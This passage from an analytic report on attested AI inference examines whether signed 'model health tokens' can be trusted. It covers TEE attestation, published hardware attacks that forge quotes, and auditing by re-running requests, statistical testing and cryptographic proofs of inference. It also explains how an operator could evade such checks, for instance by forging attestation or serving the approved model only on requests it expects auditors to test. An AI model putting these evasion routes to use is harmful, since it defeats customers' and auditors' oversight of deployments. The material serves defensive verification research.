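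MAI-1's conformance levels address part of the problem. The research level allows an operator to attest for itself. The commercial level requires an independent verification service, which Fields says eliminates self-grading. But if that service took the limit from the token, it would only repeat Northgate's arithmetic.

The highest level includes a more useful test, in which an independent tester simulates a breach and checks that the system detects it. A program that always reports 0.012 should fail this test. Fields recommends repeating the tests every six months at this level. The test report must identify the software version, but he doesn't explicitly require it to include the software's measurements. Without them, a Verifier can't tell whether a later token came from the program that passed.

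### The security-level claim

MAI-1 also requires the security-level claim as if it were part of the EAT standard. According to Tsyrulnikov, the working group removed it because such self-reports prove nothing. Consistent with his account, the published standard defines claims for the manufacturer, software version and debug status, among others, but none for a security level. The contents list in Lundblade (2025), a proof from January of that year, already has no such entry.

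Verifiers that follow MAI-1 reject any token missing a mandatory field. Because of Fields's error, a developer who used only the standard's claims would produce tokens that fail this check. To pass, the developer would have to invent a private security-level claim, which other EAT software would normally ignore and different companies could define differently.

The standard lets a token report that somebody has assessed a device's security. The token can refer to a digital letter of approval, which describes a certification the device has received. The reader gets the letter from a registrar, so they don't have to rely on the device's description of itself. The Verifier typically adds this reference, and may do so only if the device has the certification.

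AIR keeps one self-asserted claim about security, the security_mode field, which can be "production" or "evaluation". A Verifier that makes production decisions must reject "evaluation", so an honest test system's receipts can't pass as production receipts. The Verifier places no trust in the value "production", so a dishonest workload gains nothing by claiming it.

A health status could work the same way. A customer might reasonably act on a red status from Northgate's workload without checking the code, because Northgate has little reason to falsely report a problem with its own server. The customer would need to run the full set of checks before relying on a green status.

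### Whom the customer still has to trust

A token that passes every check no longer depends on Northgate's word about which program ran in the guest. It depends on several other parties instead:

| Party | What the customer relies on it to do | Who might catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, here Intel and NVIDIA | Protect the hardware keys, isolate memory and report measurements correctly | Outside security researchers |
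| Verifier | Use current reference values and apply its stated policy | A second Verifier with the same evidence |
| Code reviewers | Find false or careless calculations and reproduce the guest image | Other reviewers, if the source is public |
| People who set the tests and limits | Choose prompts that reveal real faults and a limit that separates good results from bad ones | Researchers and customers who can see the test and compare it with their own experience |

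These parties also need to be independent of Northgate, which shouldn't be able to pay a single firm to review the code, set the limit and run the Verifier.

Customers are least able to check the chip makers. A second Verifier can repeat an appraisal and another reviewer can read the code, but both would still rely on measurements that the same hardware made and signed. Tsyrulnikov states that a flaw in that hardware voids all of AIR's guarantees about the TEE. AIR has no mechanism of its own for revoking a compromised machine, so the Verifier must learn of the flaw from the vendor's advisories and stop accepting the affected versions.

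## What if the hardware is compromised, and can the claims be checked another way?

Every check on the sample token depends on a signature from Intel or NVIDIA hardware. Northgate Compute owns that hardware, and its staff can open server-0417 and attach equipment to it. Intel and AMD do not promise to protect a server against this kind of physical access, even though a health token is supposed to be a check on the operator.

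### What the chip makers promise

A threat model lists the attackers that a product should withstand. For TDX and SEV-SNP, these attackers include an operator who controls all the ordinary software outside the guest. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all offer assurances that hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. AMD also treats the server's startup firmware as untrusted.

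The hardware's security guarantees do not cover physical attacks, as AMD states for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel says that if an attacker has physical access, its usual memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected.

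A developer who rents servers from a large cloud provider may accept this exclusion, because the provider guards the building and has little reason to attack its own machines. Northgate also controls the building and the servers, but it may have a motive to attack them.

### The findings of 2025 and 2026

Researchers published five major findings between October 2025 and November 2026:

- TEE.fail showed that someone with about $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that sign Intel's attestation quotes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.
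- Fabricked let a malicious host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP guests and forge their reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- DDRop let an attacker forge the launch measurement of a TDX guest, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) demonstrated with parts that cost $159.
- Mior also gave a malicious host access to SEV-SNP guests and let it forge their reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).
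- Skyfall let a malicious host read secrets from SEV-SNP guests, including a disk-encryption key in a test.

| Finding | Made public | Platforms | Access needed | Forged attestation | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Yes, on TDX | Out of scope for both companies |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software and startup firmware | Yes | AMD released fixes from November 2025 |
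| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Host software and brief physical access | Yes, on TDX | Out of scope for both companies |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software, startup firmware and an attached device | Yes | AMD lists an August fix, with more firmware due in December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None reported | AMD lists an August fix, with more firmware due in November |

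Intel and AMD generally respond to an attack according to whether it falls within their threat models. AMD issued fixes for the three attacks that work through software. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks were out of scope. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software patch is not feasible. AMD has made at least one exception, listing fixes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for another physical attack that it considers outside its threat model.

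These are laboratory results. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The Mior team tested only one AMD chip, although the team's attack on guest memory worked in all 1,000 attempts.

### What a forged quote does to a token

A forged quote can pass every check the Verifier makes. TEE.fail presents a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which Intel's standard verification still gave its top rating, "UpToDate". With DDRop, the TDX module itself signs the report, so the signature is genuine and only the measurement is false.

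Suppose Northgate runs an altered guest on server-0417 and gives it the approved guest's MRTD. The four runtime registers don't expose the change, because the altered guest's software supplies their measurements and can supply the approved ones. The guest then puts its own signing key in the quote and signs a token with a drift of 0.012. It can use the customer's nonce, so the token is also fresh.

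If the hardware is compromised, the Verifier can no longer determine which program signed the token. The model hash, drift, measurement time and safety settings could all be made up. If Northgate has extracted the attestation key, it could even produce the token on a laptop instead of server-0417, which key binding was supposed to prevent.

GPU reports don't solve the problem of compromised hardware, because a false guest can present a real GPU report and do the work elsewhere. TEE.fail showed this by running GPU workloads outside a TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

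Some facts remain reliable even if the chip is compromised, because they don't depend on it. The customer has the answer and knows when it arrived, the auditor has the approved drift limit, and an independent log shows when somebody submitted the token.

An attacker who used Skyfall to read the workload's signing key could sign false tokens under a genuine quote, even though Skyfall didn't forge a report.

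### Patches, revocation and custody

A firmware update can fix a software flaw, and a Verifier can then refuse machines that lack the update. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the patch level to require for each processor family after Fabricked. For the EPYC 9005 series, the SNP value in the attestation report must be at least 5.

This protection starts only when a fix is released. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the first fix came out on November 26. In between, a fully updated machine was still vulnerable. Mior is a separate flaw, so a Verifier that required the Fabricked fix would still have accepted machines vulnerable to Mior. Patch levels don't help against a stolen Intel key either, because the forger can write an acceptable level into the quote.

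A vendor can revoke the certificate for a compromised key, but only after someone discovers the theft, and an operator that stole its own server's key has no reason to report it. An honest owner can instead reset an Intel server's Platform Instance Identity, so that quotes forged under the old identity no longer match a current ownership endorsement. The reset doesn't change the memory hardware, so someone with physical access could attack the machine again.

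Newer Intel processors have an optional cryptographic integrity mode for memory, which Intel recommends as additional protection against certain physical attacks. In DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch a victim's guest into debug mode only when this mode was off, which is TDX's default. But they could forge the measurement of their own guest whether it was on or off. The mode therefore does more to keep a customer's data secret than to stop an operator from lying about its software.

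Physical custody can keep an attacker away from the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that only these measures stop an attacker with a $1,000 device from getting the attestation keys. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes. According to the same post, every TEE network that published a response to the attacks of autumn 2025 either already controlled who could join or added such controls afterwards.

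A customer who suspects Northgate would need a separate company to guard the server, and that company could still employ a dishonest technician or receive a government order for access.

TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD, so the two companies' protections can fail together. Requiring evidence from both vendors therefore may not force an attacker to defeat each one separately. Different operators could instead run the same workload and compare results, since one honest operator can expose a false answer. But if the model's weights are secret, each operator that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from.

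### Tokens in an archive

Some tokens will still be on file after people lose confidence in the machines that made them. The five findings above appeared within 13 months, and MAI-1's retention period is seven years. Old signatures will still verify, but they may no longer support the same conclusion.

For an EPYC 9005 server, an auditor could classify archived tokens like this:

| Token registered in a log | SNP patch level | Exposure to the known software attacks |
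|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Below 5 | Open to Fabricked and Mior |
| February 2026 | 5 | Protected against Fabricked, open to Mior |
| After AMD's complete Mior fix | The level AMD specifies | Protected against both |

A token in the first two rows may still be true, but the auditor can no longer rule out forgery and needs other evidence, such as saved answers or records from customers. The same applies to a token issued before an attack became public, because someone else may have found the flaw earlier.

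To allow a new appraisal, the archive should contain the full quote and the vendor's revocation and patch information, not just the verdict.

Log entries also limit backdating. If Northgate extracted a key in 2027, it could sign a token dated December 2026, but it could not add that token to an honest log's 2026 entries. Logging would not remove the risk to the sample token, because Northgate's TDX server was already vulnerable to DDRop when it signed the token on December 1, 2026.

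### Re-running a sample of requests

An auditor with its own copy of Larkspur-70B can rerun some of Northgate's requests, but must do so on a machine that Northgate doesn't control. The auditor needs the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and the full request, including the system prompt.

Rounding differences make an exact comparison difficult, and they depend partly on which other requests the GPU processes at the same time. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can avoid much of this variation by using calculations that don't depend on the other requests, as *CoRun* (2026) explains. *LLM-42* (2026) saves work by making only selected requests repeatable, for uses such as audits. But if the operator knows in advance which requests an auditor will repeat, it can use the proper model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.

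*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the server's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed, allowing for small numerical differences. In a simplified example, the approved model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6200 and "no" the remainder. It chooses "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6200. An honest server might calculate 0.6201 because of rounding, while a heavily quantized model might calculate 0.5500.

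| Server | Random numbers that give a different token | Expected mismatches in 300 similar choices |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model, slightly different rounding | 0.6200 to 0.6201 | 0.03 |
| Quantized model | 0.5500 to 0.6200 | 21 |

At each step, the auditor gives its copy of the model the tokens the server has produced so far, so an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

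In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 300 output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen quantized output a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. The false alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. The method also detected simulated bugs and sampling errors. It added no overhead for the provider, but the auditor has to run the model again.

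The sampling programs also have to match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models, which can select a token without using a random number if only one token remains after filtering. If a copy uses a random number anyway, its later random choices will differ, and an honest server could appear to have cheated.

Re-running can test the model hash and the numerical settings, because other weights would tend to choose different tokens. The auditor can also run the 500 health prompts on its own copy and compare the answers with the server's. Whether it catches an occasional fault depends on the sample. If a fraction f of answers is bad and the auditor re-runs k at random, the chance of including at least one bad answer is

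1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 0.8% of answers are bad and an auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is about 91%. The operator should have to commit to its answers before the auditor chooses which ones to re-run.

Most customers can't do this themselves. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that users of a closed model have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt and seed. The developer would have to give these to an auditor, and customers would have to let the auditor see their requests.

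### Testing the answers statistically

Customers can test a closed model by sending it many questions and comparing the answers with earlier results. They need no weights, seed or special hardware. The daily tracker LiveNerf works this way.

Detecting a small change in a model takes many test questions. Suppose the approved model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly and a cheaper one answers 75%. The calculation below assumes a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change.

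| Requests sent to the cheaper model | Average score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0% | About 420 |
| 10% | 79.5% | About 40,000 |

The second change is a tenth the size of the first, but detecting it takes nearly 100 times as many questions. Song likewise argues that visible text does not reveal cheap substitutions if the provider makes them rarely enough. An operator could also recognise a public test and send its questions to the approved model.

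A statistical test can challenge a green health status by showing that the model has become worse. It can't show whether the cause is different weights, a new system prompt or a hardware fault. A model could also have the wrong weights and still get the same score.

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows mathematically that particular weights produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash would. It then sends a proof with each answer, and anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing else about the weights.

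Checking can take much less work than computing. For example, suppose a server multiplies two matrices, A and B, and reports the result C:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The checker picks a random vector, such as r = (1, 2). Multiplying B by r gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by the result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by r also gives (63, 143), so C passes. If the server had reported 51 instead of 50 in C, C times r would be (63, 145), and the check would fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual calculation takes a billion multiplications, and this check takes three million. The server must commit to C before it learns r, since otherwise it could choose a wrong result that passes.

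Proofs for language models apply related random checks to every step, including rounding and the choice of tokens. Four recent systems make different compromises:

- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves every token of an answer.
- Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights of a much larger model, but by default it proves only one token.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only sampled parts of the calculation.
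- Song also samples, but works with a provider's ordinary floating-point software.

| System | Model | Cost of proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One second per 111 tokens on one H100, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus 0.007 per opening | About 3.4 MB |
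| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 seconds on one GPU | 8 MiB |

The rows cover different guarantees. zkLLM, an earlier system that proved the whole calculation, took 388.3 seconds for Llama-2-7B, so sampling saves a lot of time. But a sampled proof can miss an error in a part it doesn't open, so it deters providers only if they expect repeated checks or penalties.

Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of checking by a factor of about 6.6. Song argues that the default settings still catch realistic shortcuts such as switching to a smaller model, which would affect nearly the whole calculation.

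Sable comes closest to proving a complete answer. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. A proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the current version suits open models.

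Both Sable and FlashProve also require an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results aren't exact enough to prove. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests. A provider would have to serve the integer version to customers and set a new baseline for the model's drift, because the conversion could otherwise look like a fault.

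For the sample token, Northgate could prove each of the 500 test answers, and customers with the baseline could calculate the drift themselves. If each prompt and answer totalled 4,096 tokens, proving one test at Sable's speed and price for a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 13 hours on one GPU and cost $32. An hourly test would need 13 GPUs for the proofs alone. A complete proof could also expose a single miscalculation that a scheduled health test would miss, because the wrong answer wouldn't match the committed model.

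The three alternatives can support different parts of the token:

| Claim | Re-running requests | Statistical tests | Complete proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved weights produced the answer | Strong evidence for sampled answers | Weak evidence | Yes |
| Drift is within its limit | Yes, with the test answers | Yes, for the auditor's own test | Yes, if the server proves every test answer |
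| No one-off miscalculation affected the answer | Only in sampled answers, if the error changes a token | No | Yes |
| The answer came from server-0417 | No | No | No |
| The GPU has approved firmware and a safe temperature | No | No | No |

Song describes his proof as evidence that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not of which GPU did the work. A customer who needs to identify the machine therefore still needs attestation or physical inspection. The other checks can limit what an operator gains from a forged quote. If an auditor re-runs randomly chosen answers that came with valid tokens and finds that the wrong model produced them, the auditor can reject those tokens without knowing whether Northgate attacked the chip, changed the software or had a faulty GPU.

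## Who issues such tokens now, and who would rely on them?

Several companies already offer attested inference, but none is known to issue a health token like Northgate Compute's. Their evidence covers the machine and its software, and customers mainly use it to confirm that the operator can't read their data.

### Attested services in use

Apple, Google and Meta run such services for consumers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before the user's device sends anything, it checks that the server's signed software measurements appear in a public log. Apple also publishes the software images so researchers can inspect the software that was measured.

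Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own chips with a similar aim. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for open confidential inference, describes Google's service as hard to verify because its code is closed and outsiders have no binary to inspect. In Meta's Private Processing, the WhatsApp client verifies the attestation.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells attested inference to businesses as Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the inference program, the rules for its containers, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The check depends on the processor:

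- On AMD machines, a proxy program on the customer's own computer sends a nonce and appraises the evidence. It relies on NVIDIA for the verdict on the GPU.
- On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes.

Every answer comes with a certificate about the policy, the processor, the GPU and the software. Cohere lists neither a hash of the weights nor any health measure, so a customer who wants to know which weights the program loads has to read its source. Cohere describes the code as open source and reproducibly built. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) had reported this in September as a plan. A careful customer would also review the proxy, which is Cohere's software too. Intel can prove that its verification service ran unmodified code, but the proof consists of SGX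 quotes, so it still depends on Intel's hardware.

Phala, a smaller provider, issues a receipt with every response. Phala's *Private Inference* says clients can check the receipt alongside an attestation report for the gateway, the server that receives their requests. Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, present a TikTok design that also gives users a hardware-signed report.

| Service | What the hardware evidence covers | Who can check it | Health measure |
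|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software | The user's device, and researchers with the published images | None known |
| Google Private AI Compute | Server software | The user's device, but outsiders can't inspect the program | None known |
| Meta Private Processing | Guest software and AMD chip | The WhatsApp client | None known |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Guest software, processor and GPU | The customer's proxy, with Intel or NVIDIA | None listed |
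| Phala | Gateway, with a receipt for each answer | The customer's client | None known |

### Who examines the evidence

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two providers of attested inference in November 2026. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE was not protecting the prompts. The attacker had also got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE.

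At NEAR AI, the flaw was in approved code inside the TEE. SGLang, the program that serves NEAR AI's models, has a weight-update function that can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach one of these functions and run malicious code.

An attack like this would leave the launch measurements unchanged. If the attacker used the update function to load a different model, a workload that hashes its weights only at startup could also keep reporting the old hash.

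Outside reviewers came close to preventing the attack. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that the control functions required no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker later combined. Four volunteer reviews, one by Miller, also missed a flaw at the reseller Venice that would let anyone who controlled its servers substitute their own encryption key and read the answers.

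Miller reports only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of dstack, a component that both Phala and NEAR AI use. He knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. A customer who relies on "independent code reviewers" for a health token may therefore be relying on a few volunteers.

### Have the main model interfaces changed?

Most business customers don't use these specialist services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 22, 2026, and found that none of them offered attested inference through its model interface. Google and Amazon both sell machines with TEEs, but customers who called their hosted models got no attestation evidence.

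Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology. He rates attested inference as "near-term", which on his scale means about two to three years of integration work.

On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes the servers as "attested confidential environments". The product is still in alpha, and IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the launch date or the price. Ansari's finding therefore still holds for OpenAI's ordinary customers, though no longer for the few in the test. Without the design, outsiders also can't tell whether the attestation evidence identifies the model.

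Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference in which prompts stay encrypted except on two kinds of server, one that turns the prompt into tokens and one that runs the model. Anthropic uses attestation to decide which software may use the encryption keys. This is key release, as in the developer's arrangement with Northgate. Customers can check it themselves only if they also receive the attestation evidence.

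Both companies have other new privacy products that work differently. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks for misuse across several conversations, with the content either kept on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's product similarly keeps logs in the customer's cloud. These products address customers' concerns about who can read their data. There is much less sign of customers asking for signed evidence of a model's condition.

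### Which standards exist

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. An individual draft needs only its author's support, unlike a working group draft, which has the support of a group of participants. The documents most closely related to model health are all individual drafts or come from outside the IETF.

| Document | Status | What it would contribute |
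|---|---|---|
| RATS architecture (RFC 9334) | Published RFC, informational | Roles and vocabulary |
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Published RFC, Proposed Standard | The token format |
| EAR and its trust ratings | Working group drafts | The Verifier's result |
| CoRIM | Working group draft | Delivery of reference values |
| AIR | Individual draft | A receipt for one answer |
| AI claims for EAT | Individual draft | Names for claims about models |
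| Sharif's lifecycle proposal | Individual draft | Records of changes to a model, such as quantization |
| AIGA | Individual draft | A governance protocol for AI agents |
| MAI-1 | Independent specification | Health metrics and their limits |

The March version of AIR was intended for informational status, so publication as an RFC would not by itself make it an Internet standard. Tsyrulnikov states that AIR provides no regulatory certification or guarantee of compliance. He says the AI claims draft covers model identification, training metadata and performance metrics, and that a future version of AIR could adopt the draft's claim numbers once they are stable. A model health figure would fit well in that draft. A registered name for the claim would let different programs read the same field, but their developers would still need to agree on how to measure model health.

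MAI-1 appears to have no adopters. Fields calls it a "Candidate Harmonized Profile", but under EU law a harmonised standard comes from a recognised European standards body at the Commission's request. He suggests that regulators and insurers could approve MAI-1 systems, but he doesn't report that any has agreed. The testing laboratories would need accreditation, and the criteria are in the private version of his specification.

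### What regulators require

Fields maps MAI-1 to seven regulatory and insurance frameworks. He acknowledges that several of the rules he cites do not specify how to bind evidence cryptographically to a model. Three of his mappings can be compared with the requirements themselves.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The article does not require signatures or a trusted execution environment (TEE). Under Article 21, a regulator can request these logs from the provider, but it would then be relying on a record that the provider's own software produced.

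A chain of MAI-1 decision receipts would make such a record harder to alter, but it could leave out information that the Act requires. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A decision receipt has a timestamp and a hash of the output but no input or names, so a provider would still need an ordinary log.

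The second is Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fields offers MAI-1's metrics as evidence of accuracy and robustness, and the TEE as evidence of protection against tampering. But the article requires providers to declare accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Entropy and drift don't measure accuracy, so a broken model can have a green status, as the shop's did.

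A TEE is more relevant to cybersecurity. However, the tampering provision is in paragraph 5, which Fields's mapping omits. That provision covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system. It does not require providers to prove that they themselves are running the approved model, and such proof is the main reason for giving a regulator attestation evidence.

The last is OMB M-26-04, a US government memorandum on buying language models. Fields says the evidence it calls for includes bias evaluations, benchmark scores and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. He proposes to meet this requirement with the adversarial tests at MAI-1's highest level. Those tests present the attestation system with old nonces, altered tokens, invalid quotes and simulated metric breaches. They can show that the system rejects bad evidence, but a model could pass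 them all while giving biased or dangerous answers.

Fields's draft clause for EU assessments also requires providers to keep attestation records for ten years under Article 11(1), but the ten-year rule is in Article 18 and covers technical documentation. Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Regulators can still accept signed evidence, or ask for it where the rules' general wording allows. But a company can comply without it, so these rules alone give Northgate little reason to issue tokens.

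### Courts, insurers and buyers

Courts may need to establish which model produced a disputed output. Fields cites a 2025 US trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and argues that Tesla could not establish this with cryptographic certainty. A receipt could help if the workload had signed it at the time and someone had kept it.

US courts can already admit computer records without hardware attestation. Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify that an electronic process gives accurate results, or that a copy has the same hash as the original. An attested receipt would mainly make such a record more convincing when the operator had a motive to change it.

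Private inference also makes some evidence harder to obtain. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that a lawsuit by the New York Times forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats, and that OpenAI plans encryption that would prevent even OpenAI from accessing conversations. If the operator has no copy, a court can do little with a receipt's hashes until the customer supplies the original messages.

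Fields argues that signed health metrics would let insurers price AI risks from data instead of questionnaires. He reports that at least nine insurance groups filed to adopt exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026, and that specialist insurers such as Armilla AI have entered the market. This suggests that insurers want better evidence, but not necessarily signed metrics. Fields says underwriters report a lack of such metrics, yet the remark he quotes from Armilla's chief executive is about how few data scientists run rigorous stress tests. Armilla runs more than 50 automated tests, and Munich Re asks for historical performance data.

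To set a price, an insurer needs to know how a metric relates to losses. Suppose 200 insured systems stay green all year and two of them lead to claims, while another 200 have at least one red status and three lead to claims. With so few claims, the difference between 1% and 1.5% could easily be chance. Insurers don't have even this much data, because there is no record of MAI-1 systems in use. Signatures would stop an operator from editing its system's history, but this is useful to an insurer only once that history helps predict losses.

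Buyers could move faster because they can write a requirement into a contract. Fields compares this with PCI-DSS, the security standard for card payments, which spread through merchants' contracts with their banks. The card industry could impose that standard because merchants needed to accept cards, but MAI-1 has no comparable sponsor.

Under his sample government clause, a buyer would reject any system that can't produce valid MAI-1 receipts. The public text isn't enough to build a complete implementation, so the clause could disqualify every bidder or leave them dependent on Fields for the private version. A buyer could instead ask for evidence that suppliers can already produce, such as a composite attestation of the processor and GPU and a reproducible build, along with a signed hash of the weights. The contract could also let the buyer send its own test prompts without notice.

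### Workload certificates for international agreements

Governments might want similar evidence about one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers agreements that cover thousands of AI chips over several months. For example, two states might agree not to deploy a powerful model widely until tests show that its risks are manageable.

A hardware-backed workload certificate is a signed statement from a chip about the work it did. A state would declare which code, model and data it used. Security features in its chips would log traces of the chips' activity, and a confidential analysis would compare those traces with the declaration. Inspectors could then have the agreed tests run on the declared model without receiving a copy.

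This is harder than checking server-0417 because the inspecting state may not trust the country that supplied the chips. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design. The verification software also has to find the real model and data in a chip's memory, even if the other side has disguised them. Neither method is ready for use.

Certificates also cover only the chips that issue them. A secret data centre would issue none, and the declared ones could all have valid certificates. Verification therefore has to account for undeclared computing as well, and Baker and colleagues combine six largely independent layers:

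| Layer | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and model a chip used |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the state declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or activity |

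If power readings suggested that a data centre did the equivalent of 10,000 chip-months of work, but the declared workloads accounted for only 8,000, inspectors would ask about the other 2,000 even if every certificate were valid. The readings don't depend on a signing key inside the chips, so stealing that key wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

According to Baker and colleagues, the personnel layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. They also warn that verification could expose sensitive information or concentrate power, and suggest limiting it to large-scale computing.

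### Starting with cooperative operators

Ansari rated twenty ways to govern AI systems in use. For each, he considered four possible adversaries (the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user, and someone who modifies it) at three levels of capability, which gives twelve cases. These are the ratings most relevant to model health tokens:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
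|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Ansari rates the test reports as deployable because vendors already offer them, but none of the vendors signs the results. He puts cryptographically attested test results, the nearest equivalent of a signed health measurement, in the "requires research" category, which he associates with five to ten years of work. That may be too pessimistic, since Schnabl et al. and Chantasantitam et al. have built working prototypes. His view that no production system issues a certificate for each output also reflects his choice of four large vendors. Phala issues receipts, but to meet Ansari's definition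 of a certificate, each one would have to cover the input, the weights and the TEE's configuration.

Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, since such a state could control the building, the staff and the hardware. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings of adequacy against adversaries. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanisms working against states because they combine several layers and assume future research, whereas Ansari rates each mechanism separately.

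Ansari's results support starting with operators that want the checks to work. Such an operator would not forge a quote, but it could still deploy the wrong build, miss a server during an update or be attacked from outside. A token could reveal the wrong build or the missed server to customers who knew the approved measurements. At NEAR AI, public configuration files and attestation evidence let an outside company find the missing password months before the attack, but nobody acted on the finding in time.

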